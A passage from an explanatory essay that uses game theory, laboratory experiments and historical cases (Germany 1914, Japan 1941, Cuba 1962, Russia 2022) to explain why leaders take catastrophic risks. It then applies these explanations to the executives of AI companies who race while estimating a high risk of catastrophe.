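If these probabilities are accurate, both states are ordinary in about 42% of pairs. These pairs go to war only because neither state can tell what kind of rival it faces. A slightly lower chance of meeting a vulnerable rival could prevent these wars. If that chance were 20%, an ordinary state would expect a strike with a probability of only 30% as long as other ordinary states held back, so it could hold back too.

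Nobody in this example misjudges anything, but misjudgement could cause the same war. If only 2% of states were aggressors and everyone believed the figure was 10%, vulnerable states would strike when they had no need to, and ordinary states would follow. Such a state helps cause a catastrophe by overestimating the danger from its rival, whereas Martin went ahead with his project because he underestimated a danger.

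Fear does not always lead to attack. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that one side's aggression encourages the other's if the advantage of moving first is large and conflict does little damage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression has more reason to back down. Suppose that states A and B would each lose 150 if both attacked, but a state that was attacked and didn't fight back would lose only 100. Then A would do better to hold back, however likely it thought a strike by B was.

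### When defence looks like preparation for attack

Fear can also build for years before anyone has to decide whether to strike. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which a state makes itself safer in ways that make other states less safe. The others then arm to protect themselves, and the first state feels less safe again. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

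For example, a state may dig bomb shelters only to help its people survive a war. But the shelters would also protect them from retaliation if their own government attacked first. Suppose that A's shelters reduce its loss in a mutual attack from 60 to 10 but do not help in a surprise attack, because people have no time to reach them. A's limit then falls from 33% to 18%. B sees that A has less to fear from a war and may start digging too, which lowers B's limit in the same way. Once both have shelters, it takes less suspicion to start a war between them.

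Thomas Schelling warns that too great a capacity to destroy an enemy's weapons by surprise may lead the enemy to strike first, to avoid losing them. His warning is quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on his book.

### Experiments that remove the reward for attacking

Historians find it hard to tell whether a government attacked out of fear or for gain, because most attackers say they were defending themselves. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game to separate fear from other motives. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press their own button.

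Players had no financial reason to press the button, because pressing could only leave them with less money than mutual restraint. They also had no history with each other to be angry about. But a spiteful or competitive player might still have pressed, to finish with 1,400 yen against the other's 500. To check this, the researchers ran a version in which only one player in each pair could press. That player could still finish ahead but had nothing to fear from the other. About half of players pressed when both could, compared with 1 of 26 when only one could.

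Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated the two-button game with smaller losses in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). Their 176 students each received 1,000 yen, about $9, and could lose half of it. In the table below, the limit is the probability of an attack above which a player would earn more on average by pressing. It comes from the formula for the two states, assuming that if both players press, each is equally likely to be first.

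| Experiment | Players who could press | Loss if the other pressed first | Limit | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, both can press | 32 | 1,000 yen | 18% | 50% |
| 2013, only one can press | 26 | none | pressing never pays | 4% |
| 2013, players divided into groups | 132 | 1,000 yen | 18% | 30% |
| 2017, players divided into groups | 176 | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the two-button games of 2013, the share of players who pressed was above the 18% limit, so a player who predicted that share correctly would have earned more by pressing too. The fear was justified, but only because other people were also afraid. In 2017, the share was below the 33% limit, and players who pressed could expect to earn about 42 yen less than if they had held back. They either overestimated the danger or were willing to pay to avoid the worst outcome.

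Questionnaire answers also suggested that fear was a motive. Students who had pressed the button in 2017 rated their earlier concern that the other player would press faster at an average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those who had not pressed. Of the 34 who pressed, only five said they would be more satisfied with a successful attack than with mutual restraint. But the students answered after the game, when those who had attacked had a reason to present themselves as defensive.

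The 2017 study did not repeat the version with one button, so the best evidence against spite still comes from 26 people. Some of them may have held back because attacking someone defenceless feels worse than attacking someone who could attack them. In 2017, 30% of men pressed the button but only 5% of women did. The researchers had not expected this difference, and the 2013 experiments had not clearly shown it. All the players in 2017 were students at one Japanese university.

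Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game in which two players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, could earn little afterwards and could not strike back. They used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but fear led as many as 80% of players to strike, according to Abbink and colleagues, even though nobody gained money by it. Some pairs built enough trust to stay at peace.

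### Groups, hope and snap decisions

States are groups, and people may behave differently in groups. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research which found that belonging to a group makes people greedier. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) found that the desire to protect their own group led people both to retaliate against another group and to attack it first. When the researchers removed the threat from the other group, the attacks stopped completely.

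Merely belonging to different groups seems to matter less. In the 2017 experiment, students joined a Klee group or a Kandinsky group based on which painter they preferred, and 19.3% pressed the button whether their opponent came from their own group or the other one. But *Aggression, fast and slow*, which covers four studies of a similar game with repeated decisions, found that people tended to strike by default. They could overcome this impulse against members of their own group but usually not against outsiders. If striking is people's first impulse, a leader with only minutes to decide may be more likely to attack than one with a week.

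*Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes a group version of the button game. People who faced a possible attack felt intense fear and hope but, contrary to expectation, were no more likely to strike first. Making people afraid may therefore not be enough to make them attack.

Fear may not be the most important emotion. The organisational psychologist Nir Halevy varied the risk of attack in the button game and found that a higher risk led to more strikes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, he concluded that a lack of hope had more to do with these strikes than fear did. But hope in this game is close to believing that the other player will hold back, which means a low *p* in the example of the two states. Two people may be equally frightened of what an attack would do to them, but only the one who expects an attack has a reason to strike.

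### Remedies for fear, and why greed defeats them

If both sides are afraid, each can make the other safer by showing that it does not intend to attack. But governments have good reason to doubt friendly words, because a state planning a surprise attack would use them too. Inspections can help. Suppose inspectors always clear a peaceful state and catch four in five aggressors. After a clean report, the chance that a rival is an aggressor falls from 10% to about 2%. That is below even the vulnerable state's limit of 5.6%, so both states can hold back if both receive clean reports and each knows that the other has. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a peaceful state might even want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing an attack.

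A state can also make its weapons harder to destroy. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy all at once. Suppose such forces ensure that any attack leads to full retaliation, and A and B each lose 60, whoever strikes first. Then *c*, *h* and *m* are all 60, and the limit rises to 100%. A does better to hold back unless it is certain that B will strike, and even if it is certain, it gains nothing by going first. It can therefore wait to find out whether a warning is a false alarm.

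Openness about weapons can encourage attacks, as Abbink and colleagues found when they added an arms race to the first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, players could earn a few Australian dollars and buy a "rocket" for one dollar. For 1.50 dollars, a player with more rockets could wipe out the other's earnings and nearly all their future income. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. Players struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets the other had. This makes sense because a player who does not know whether she is ahead risks ruining herself by striking. But secrecy did not significantly reduce spending on rockets. In real negotiations, an inspection that proves a state is not preparing an attack may also reveal that the state is too weak to survive one.

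Disarmament carries a similar risk, because it may reassure a rival only if the rival believes that it will last. Only 1 of 26 players attacked an opponent who had no working button, and the 2017 study suggests that such results bear on the debate over Article 9, the clause in Japan's constitution that restricts its use of military force. But strikes were far more common in the arms-race game when one player started half a rocket ahead. The opponent without a button could never become dangerous, while a player behind in the arms race could buy more rockets, so a stronger player might strike now to avoid having to keep up the race.

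All of these remedies work only if the other side prefers peace. Suppose that A gains 20 by striking a restrained rival instead of losing 20. A then does better by striking no matter what B does, since it gets 20 rather than 0 if B holds back and −60 rather than −100 if B strikes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the races for private gain, and convincing A that B is peaceful will not help. It may make matters worse if A had been holding back because it thought B was too strong to attack.

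Weapons that survive a first strike can still deter a greedy state, but only if it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the attack. If A would lose 80 from retaliation, a prize of 20 leaves it with a net loss of 60, so A holds back. If the prize is 100, A still comes out 20 ahead and attacks. To deter A, B then has to make retaliation more damaging or the prize smaller. But B may not know whether A is greedy or afraid. If B adds weapons to threaten heavier retaliation and A was only afraid, A may take them as a sign that B is about to strike.

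## Leaders who gambled, and observers who did not expect it

In the arms-race game, a player who was ahead had a reason to strike before the other caught up. Historians call a war that starts for this reason a preventive war. The attacker fears being weaker in a few years, whereas a pre-emptive attacker expects to be attacked soon. The two most discussed examples are Germany's decision to risk war in 1914 and Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Some leaders in each country wanted a war of some kind, so neither is a pure case of an unwanted catastrophe. But none wanted the war they got, which lasted about four years and ended in the collapse of their own regime.

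### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Russia was likely to defend Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and a week later Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

German generals planned to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia, which they expected to mobilise slowly. But Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border, and by about 1917 the German plan would probably no longer work. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that he wanted a preventive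 war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning.

The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was also afraid of waiting. In his diary for July 1914, his assistant Kurt Riezler wrote that Bethmann thought the future belonged to Russia, which weighed on Germany like a nightmare. In 1918 Bethmann told the politician Conrad Haussmann that the war had been preventive in a certain sense, because the generals had said that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. Jagow and Bethmann were both looking back on a disaster they had helped to cause, and historians dispute whether Riezler rewrote his diary entries. Moltke's remark of 1912 is better evidence, because others noted it at the time.

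These leaders knew they were taking a large risk. According to Riezler, Bethmann said in early July that action against Serbia could lead to a world war, although he hoped Russia would back down and its alliance with France would then weaken. On 29 July, Moltke warned Bethmann in writing that a general war would destroy civilisation in almost all of Europe for decades. Germany declared war on Russia three days later. The leaders mainly accepted a known risk, but Bethmann also misjudged Britain. He hoped until late July that it would stay neutral, although the German ambassador in London had repeatedly warned that it might not. When the British foreign secretary gave the same warning on 29 July, Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, but it was too late.

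Not everyone accepts fear as the main motive. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe. If he is right, a Russian promise of peace would have made little difference. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility among several governments.

The political scientists Ole Holsti and Robert North and their colleagues looked for fear in the diplomatic messages of all the main governments by coding statements about hostility, threat and military strength. They concluded that leaders who feel threatened enough may go to war even when they think they are the weaker side. Holsti also found that leaders tended to see few choices for themselves and many for their opponents. If each side believes this, each will wait for the other to give way. But officials who wanted to avoid blame also had a reason to write that their governments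 had no choice, so the messages may not show what they believed.

For most of the crisis, investors seem to have expected peace. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices showed little sign of a coming general war until late July. If a government's bonds would lose 30% of their value in a war, a 10% chance of war should lower their price by about 3%. A price that hardly moves therefore implies that investors think war very unlikely or expect it to do little financial damage. Unlike most citizens, investors stood to lose money if they were wrong. They had some reason for calm, since crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war, but those near misses may have made them overconfident. Bergson's feeling that the war was both probable and impossible may have been common.

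### A promise that a stronger rival would break

Political scientists have another explanation for preventive wars, which does not assume that leaders misjudge the situation or like to gamble. James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both prefer. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it becomes stronger. Robert Powell (2006) developed this argument and showed that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts.

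Suppose a declining state and a rising state disagree over territory worth 100. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance next year, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. If the declining state fights today, it expects 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits, it will get no more than 40, because the rising state could expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war next year and won't accept less, so the declining state fights today.

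Both would do better if they could agree now that the declining state will keep 55. The rising state would get 45, while a war today would give it an average of 30. But next year the rising state would have no reason to honour the agreement.

In this example, the declining state fights if it would lose more from the shift in power, here 30, than the two sides together would lose in a war, here 20. If each side would lose 20 in a war instead of 10, the total would be 40 and the declining state would wait. The theory therefore has trouble explaining the choices of leaders who expected a ruinous war, as Moltke said he did.

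The explanation is more plausible if those leaders thought war was coming anyway. A declining state that is certain of war next year compares 60 − 10 today with 30 − 10 later. The losses from war, 10 on both sides, cancel out however large they are, just as the damage from unsafe AI cancels out in Tan's model. The explanation therefore depends heavily on Moltke's belief that war was unavoidable, and he had only weak evidence for it. Russia's railways and new regiments showed what it would be able to do in 1917, but not that it would attack.

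### What Japan's leaders knew in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the war made it more dependent on imports that it could hardly afford. Kobayashi (2025) reports in *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦* ("The War against America from the Viewpoint of Prospect Theory") that military spending rose from 10.9% of government spending in 1936 to 39.5% in 1940. In 1936, about 86% of Japan's imports came from outside the area it controlled or dominated.

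In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, which its leaders thought would not provoke a war. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets and cutting off oil. At the end of the month, the chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the Emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. Waiting therefore made Japan weaker, like the declining state in the example, while the American navy was growing quickly.

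Nagano was not confident of victory either. Saito (2014), in *リアリズムとリベラリズムの相克* ("The Conflict between Realism and Liberalism"), quotes an admiral's notes on Nagano's audience with the Emperor. Nagano's papers predicted victory, but when the Emperor asked about a long war, Nagano admitted he could not count on winning one. The Emperor wondered how anyone could start a war without a prospect of success.

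The army had studied the question in detail. In 1939 it set up a group of economists, known as the Akimaru unit after the officer who ran it, to compare Japan's economic strength with that of its possible enemies. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino has found several of its reports. He describes them, and the related work of the War Ministry, in a paper on the unit's conclusions. Makino, in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論*, gives these assessments:

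| Date | Who made the assessment | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 or early 1941 | Economists in the Akimaru unit | Japan could not fight a war twice the size of the one in China |
| January 1941 | War Ministry planners | A campaign in South-East Asia was broadly possible if it lasted under two years and the Soviet Union stayed out; a long war would be very dangerous |
| March 1941 | War Ministry planners | Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80% in the first year of war and 65–70% in the second |
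| Autumn 1941, after the oil embargo | War Ministry planners | They could make no confident forecast beyond two years |

In the first half of 1941, the army held back because of these figures. Officers who wanted to seize South-East Asia agreed that Japan could not sustain a war with the United States and Britain. After the embargo, similar figures no longer deterred them.

The Akimaru unit also looked for ways in which Japan might win. In a July 1941 report, it estimated that American industry could cover all of Britain's shortages within 12 to 18 months, with $8 billion of military supplies to spare. But it warned that Britain's ability to fight would collapse if Germany and Italy sank ships faster than Britain and America could build them. On 15 November, the government approved a similar war plan, in which Japan and its allies would force Britain to surrender, and Britain would help bring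 the United States to the negotiating table.

This hope was poorly founded. Makino notes that the unit underestimated how many ships America could build. In its report on Germany, the unit also warned that German economic strength would peak in 1941, and that Germany could not sustain a long war unless it defeated the Soviet Union within about two months and could then use Soviet production. The campaign against the Soviet Union had lasted almost five months when Japan's leaders approved their plan. They accepted that Japan would probably lose a long war, but overestimated their chance of avoiding one.

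One of Akimaru's colleagues later recalled that the decision for war came from elsewhere, and that the economists sensed the mood and added that even a very strong enemy economy might be possible to break. If he was right, they included this hopeful point partly because of the wish to fight.

### Loss, need or decline

In a 2018 book about the same economists, Makino uses prospect theory to explain why accurate information did not prevent the war. If Japan avoided war, it would run out of oil and have to give in within a few years. Going to war would probably lead to a crushing defeat but offered a small chance of a tolerable peace. On this account, better evidence of Japan's weakness could have made war look more attractive by making decline without war look more certain.

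Kobayashi applies the theory to the army, which refused to withdraw from China. In October 1941 General Hideki Tojo, then army minister, called withdrawal the heart of the matter. On 5 November, as prime minister, he told an imperial conference that Japan had sent a million men, suffered well over 100,000 deaths and spent tens of billions of yen, and that all this had to bear fruit. A new war could not undo these losses, but Tojo was comparing his options with an outcome in which they had achieved something.

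Prospect theory alone does not explain why Japan went to war, however. Suppose that defeat would be a loss of 100, and that war offers a 90% chance of defeat and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Someone who simply averaged the outcomes would fight if withdrawing meant a loss of more than 90. The earlier formula for how people value losses lowers that threshold only slightly, to 89. If people also treat the 90% chance as if it were 77%, the threshold falls to 74. In either case, Japan's leaders would gamble only if they found withdrawal almost as bad as a crushing defeat.

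A historian has to explain that valuation. Kobayashi criticises an earlier study by Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte (1997) for not showing why compromise seemed such an enormous loss. He attributes this to the army's long pursuit of Chinese resources and its resentment of an international order led by Britain and the United States. Levi and Whyte also treated the army, the navy and the civilian government as a single decision-maker. Kobayashi avoids this by studying only the army, but he still has to infer its reference point from documents while already knowing what it chose. When he calls war the inevitable choice, he claims more than the theory can support.

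Need may also have motivated Japan's leaders. The navy could not sail without oil, so a small extra supply would be of little use, while enough to keep the fleet running would be worth a great deal. According to Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe's memoirs, Nagano compared Japan in September to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. *太平洋戦争* ("The Pacific War"), a chapter in a study of preventive war, gives more weight to the shift in power. It argues that Japan's leaders thought only war could stop the decline and pinned their hopes on a short one.

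In November 1941, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored its oil supply and stopped obstructing Japan's efforts to end the war in China on its own terms. If the offer was sincere, oil would have been enough to postpone war with the United States, which suggests that Japan was driven by need and fear of decline. But the army would not give up its position in China even to get oil, which suggests that it also wanted to avoid a loss. The United States insisted on withdrawal from China, so the two motives were never tested separately.

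Japan's decision-making process may have added to the danger. Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, describes a complicated process that left nobody feeling responsible for starting the war. Tsuneki (2019), in *特集「リスク選択とデモクラシー」に寄せて*, an introduction to a symposium on risk and democracy, also links the lack of clear leadership to the choice of a high-risk option. Each official could hope that somebody else would stop the war, much as bystanders leave an emergency to others.

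### Why Washington expected caution

American leaders did not expect Japan to respond to the embargo by attacking. According to Saito, they were optimistic that severe sanctions would deter Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, believed that Japanese ideas, however dangerous, would not extend to fighting the United States.

Stimson judged war against Japan's position at the time, and by that standard war was absurd. If an observer values a rival's present position at 0 and the average result of a war for that rival at −60, he will expect peace. But if the rival government believes that its position will soon fall to −80, it prefers war by 20, even if it agrees with the observer about how bad the war would be. An observer who judges a rival's options by his own reference point will therefore be most surprised by rivals whose position is getting worse. Sanctions make this error worse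 because they lower the value of peace for the rival.

American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake over Cuba. On 19 September 1962, they completed an estimate of the Soviet military build-up there. They concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to install missiles that could strike the United States, because that would be a far greater risk than it had taken before. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

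Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, defends it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He says his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from past Soviet behaviour, from the strength of American feeling about Cuba and from the assumption that Soviet leaders understood that feeling. He writes, "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He explains that such forecasts usually assume a foreign leader is sane, has to consult others, respects his country's established interests and is well informed. They fail when the leader does something that looks suicidal to the observer.

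The existing military balance looked worse to Moscow than to Washington. In an interview about his years as a nuclear war planner, Daniel Ellsberg says that in 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States also had many shorter-range missiles and several thousand planes within reach of Soviet territory. A Soviet leader who took equality with the United States as his reference point was already losing, and missiles in Cuba offered a quick way to catch up. The estimate said the missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but the analysts gave more weight to the danger of upsetting a situation they thought Moscow wanted to preserve.

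Kent would reject this criticism. He points out that seeing the world through the rival's eyes is the first rule of the job, and that his Soviet experts tried to do so. He thinks the Soviet leaders misjudged how the United States would respond, and that their decision on 28 October to remove the missiles proved it. This is fair, but his analysts made a separate error when they assumed that Khrushchev knew, as they did, how angry Americans would be. A correct forecast of what a well-informed leader would do can still fail to predict what a badly informed one does. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from the episode that being aware of such mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

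Assuming that every rival is about to gamble would be no better. Kent warns that officials who constantly hear worst-case forecasts will either stop listening or be frightened into bad decisions. Evidence of a gamble is also much easier to find afterwards. American agencies collected more than a thousand reports from Cuba in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these deserved serious attention, but none had arrived before the estimate was finished.

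### The forecasts of early 2022

By early 2022 Russia had gathered well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine. The American and British governments publicly warned of an invasion, but the French and German governments were more doubtful, as were many independent analysts. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, urged people not to panic. He may have been trying to protect the economy, so his public statements may not reflect what he expected.

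Russia invaded on 24 February. The following month, the head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right to predict an attack. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but they wrongly expected Vladimir Putin to see it, or to find the other options acceptable.

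These are different errors, and the invasion alone does not show which one mattered more. If Putin regarded Ukraine's growing ties with the West as a loss that would soon become permanent, the doubters used the wrong reference point. If he expected an easy victory, they wrongly assumed that he knew what they knew. He sent columns toward Kyiv that were too weak to take a defended city, which suggests that he did expect an easy victory. American officials correctly predicted the invasion but also misjudged the war, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

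Unlike Kent's analysts in September 1962, the Americans had intelligence about the rival's actual plans, so they did not need to work out whether an attack would be sensible. The doubters relied more on that kind of reasoning, and it misled them.

### Powers that accepted defeat

Ellsberg, who also did staff work during the Cuban Missile Crisis and later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, thought such gambles were normal. In *Ellsberg on Nuclear War and Ukraine* (2022), he argues that leaders will "risk and even sacrifice almost any number of humans" to avoid nearly certain defeat or humiliation in the short run. He includes the leaders' own humiliation as well as their countries'.

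The interview *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) shows how this could apply to people who do not want a catastrophe. Ellsberg says that no American or Soviet leader ever decided to wipe out life on earth, but all of them were willing to threaten nuclear war and prepare for it. He thinks some American presidents may have been reluctant to make such threats but feared losing office if opponents called them weak. He also describes a conversation in which Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, explained why he had continued a secret biological weapons programme he was ashamed of: the military had threatened to overthrow him, and he did not want to sacrifice his other reforms.

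In these examples, a leader puts millions of people at risk to avoid a smaller personal loss. The owners of an insolvent bank are similarly tempted to gamble when creditors bear most of the losses. A president who expects to lose the next election if he backs down may find a 1% risk of war acceptable, even if his country would not.

Ellsberg draws on long experience, but his claim is too broad if it means that leaders usually gamble. Suppose 100 leaders face defeat and ten take a desperate risk. A historian who studies only those ten will find that all of them faced defeat, and may conclude that defeat makes leaders reckless. To find the true rate of 10%, the historian also has to count the 90 who gave up. The study of preventive war has the same problem, because when a declining power does nothing, there is no war for historians to study.

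Ellsberg himself gives two counterexamples. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union accepted it in Afghanistan, although both could have used nuclear weapons. He says almost nobody he knew in the 1940s and 1950s expected the world to go 70 years without another nuclear attack. In this case, the pessimists underestimated restraint. The Soviet Union also let its allies in Eastern Europe break away in 1989, when its power was declining and it still had a huge army there.

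Ellsberg's explanation is that a superpower could lose to a much weaker country and remain a superpower. It would lose far more prestige and influence if the other superpower defeated it, and he thinks it is untested whether a leader would accept that. The Cuban Missile Crisis was at least a partial test. Ellsberg believes both Kennedy and Khrushchev were bluffing and expected to negotiate, although their subordinates nearly started a war. Khrushchev publicly withdrew his missiles and accepted the humiliation. He could do so partly because Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Two years later his colleagues removed him from power, and Cuba was among their complaints.

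## Belief, fear and restraint in the race to build advanced AI

Historians waited years for the diaries and minutes that show what the leaders of 1914 and 1941 expected. The people who run the leading AI companies have already said in public how dangerous they think their work could be. Several have put the chance of a catastrophe at around 10% or higher, and they have gone on building. Each possible explanation predicts something different about them:

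| Explanation | What developers should say about the danger | How they should behave | What should slow them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | It is small | Much the same whether or not rivals slow down | Clear evidence of danger |
| Acceptance under competition | It is substantial | Go ahead alone, but support limits that bind everyone | Assurance that rivals will slow down too |
| Desperation | It is substantial, but falling behind is worse | Take more risks when behind than when ahead | A tolerable outcome for the loser |
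| Fear of a rival | It is greater if the rival wins | Race hardest against the rival they trust least | Evidence that the rival is cautious or far behind |

These can overlap, since an executive may underestimate the danger and also fear a rival. Misjudgement is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows the true risk.

### What researchers and executives say they believe

Many of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey that Roussel and colleagues used saw a substantial risk of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that 40% of those surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. These answers are three years old, and many experts now expect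 such AI within a decade. Most of the researchers had no say in what the leading companies built.

The executives' statements are more direct evidence. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation.

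The figures are not strictly comparable, because a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation could leave many people alive. Legg gave his in 2011 and Amodei in 2023, so neither figure is based on the systems of 2026. Neither man said how much the risk would fall if his own company stopped building advanced AI.

Amodei (2026) has since objected, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, to treating the risk as a fixed number. He says some people picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", when the danger depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks they can make the risks very small with the right choices. This is compatible with his earlier figure if he doubts that everyone will make those choices.

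These executives are not making the same mistake as Martin, who took a 10% risk for a 1% risk. They could still be underestimating the danger if the evidence supports a much higher figure. Yudkowsky and Soares think a catastrophe is far more likely than not.

### Normal risk, optimism and words not fully believed

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why anyone would build a technology that would kill its builders too. They see some truth in the game-theoretic answer that an engineer who thinks OpenAI or Google will destroy the world with or without him may as well take the salary. But If Anyone Builds It gives more weight to ordinary psychology.

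Part of the explanation is that people in the field have become used to extreme risk. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously within 50 years. A 10% risk is 10,000 times as high, yet AI researchers discuss such figures in casual conversation. Anaesthetists once made a similar mistake. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 anaesthetics ended in death. Anaesthetists thought this was low compared with the rate of surgical complications. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and deaths eventually fell to less than a hundredth of the old rate. Anaesthetists were not racing one another, so their case suggests people can tolerate an avoidable danger without any pressure from rivals. But anaesthetists could count deaths and learn from them, which nobody can do with extinction.

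Optimism also plays a part, since people who start companies tend to overestimate their chances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge but puts the chance of any trouble at 20%. They also say that the people who fully understood the threat did not start AI companies. Such selection could make a whole industry too optimistic even if no one in it engaged in wishful thinking. If 100 engineers put the risk at 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and only those at 20% or below are willing to build, the builders' average estimate is 10.5%, compared with 50.5% for all the engineers. Either average could be closer to the truth.

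Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives do not fully believe their own warnings. In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief or horror in such remarks, and guess that talking about the end of the world made people sound visionary in certain circles. As with Clara and her riverside house, we can judge an executive's belief better by what he will give up to reduce a danger than by his tone. Some evidence of that kind emerged in 2026.

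The historical examples are weaker support. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died when one of his engines exploded in 1930, and the chemist Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with a product he insisted was safe. These stories show that inventors sometimes harm themselves, but not how often, because people rarely tell stories about careful inventors.

### Developers who think the gamble is worthwhile

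Some developers think the danger is small. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A few prominent figures do not regard human extinction as the worst outcome. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity. According to If Anyone Builds It, Google's co-founder Larry Page fell out with Elon Musk over a similar question. People who hold this view do not see extinction by AI as an unwanted catastrophe, so they may have less reason to prevent it.

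Others think the benefits justify a substantial risk. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The prospect of such cures is a serious argument for building AI, but a weaker one for building it quickly. If advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives, even ignoring future generations. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 points.

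Amodei also argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when Anthropic is in the lead. But he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Each developer that reasons this way has the motive to race that Tan calls the saviour premium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises this position in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, where he reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as a commitment to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

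By their own account, many of these developers are closer to Ines than to Martin. The next question is whether they are right that the alternative is worse.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Musk had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he founded the AI company xAI. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet because he did not want to make *Terminator* real, but had come to realise it was happening with or without him. Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, "I'd rather be a participant". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, in which case he would at least like to be alive to see it.

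If restraint changes nothing, the size of the danger doesn't affect the decision to join the race, as in one of the formal race models. This removes a reason to stay out but doesn't give a reason to join. Musk joined because he preferred to take part, a motive that is neither desperation nor fear of a rival.

The claim that restraint changes nothing can also be true of each company acting alone but false of all of them together. Suppose six companies are racing, and each believes, correctly, that leaving would delay advanced AI by only a month. If all six left, there would be no race. Joining the race also adds a competitor, which increases the risk in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

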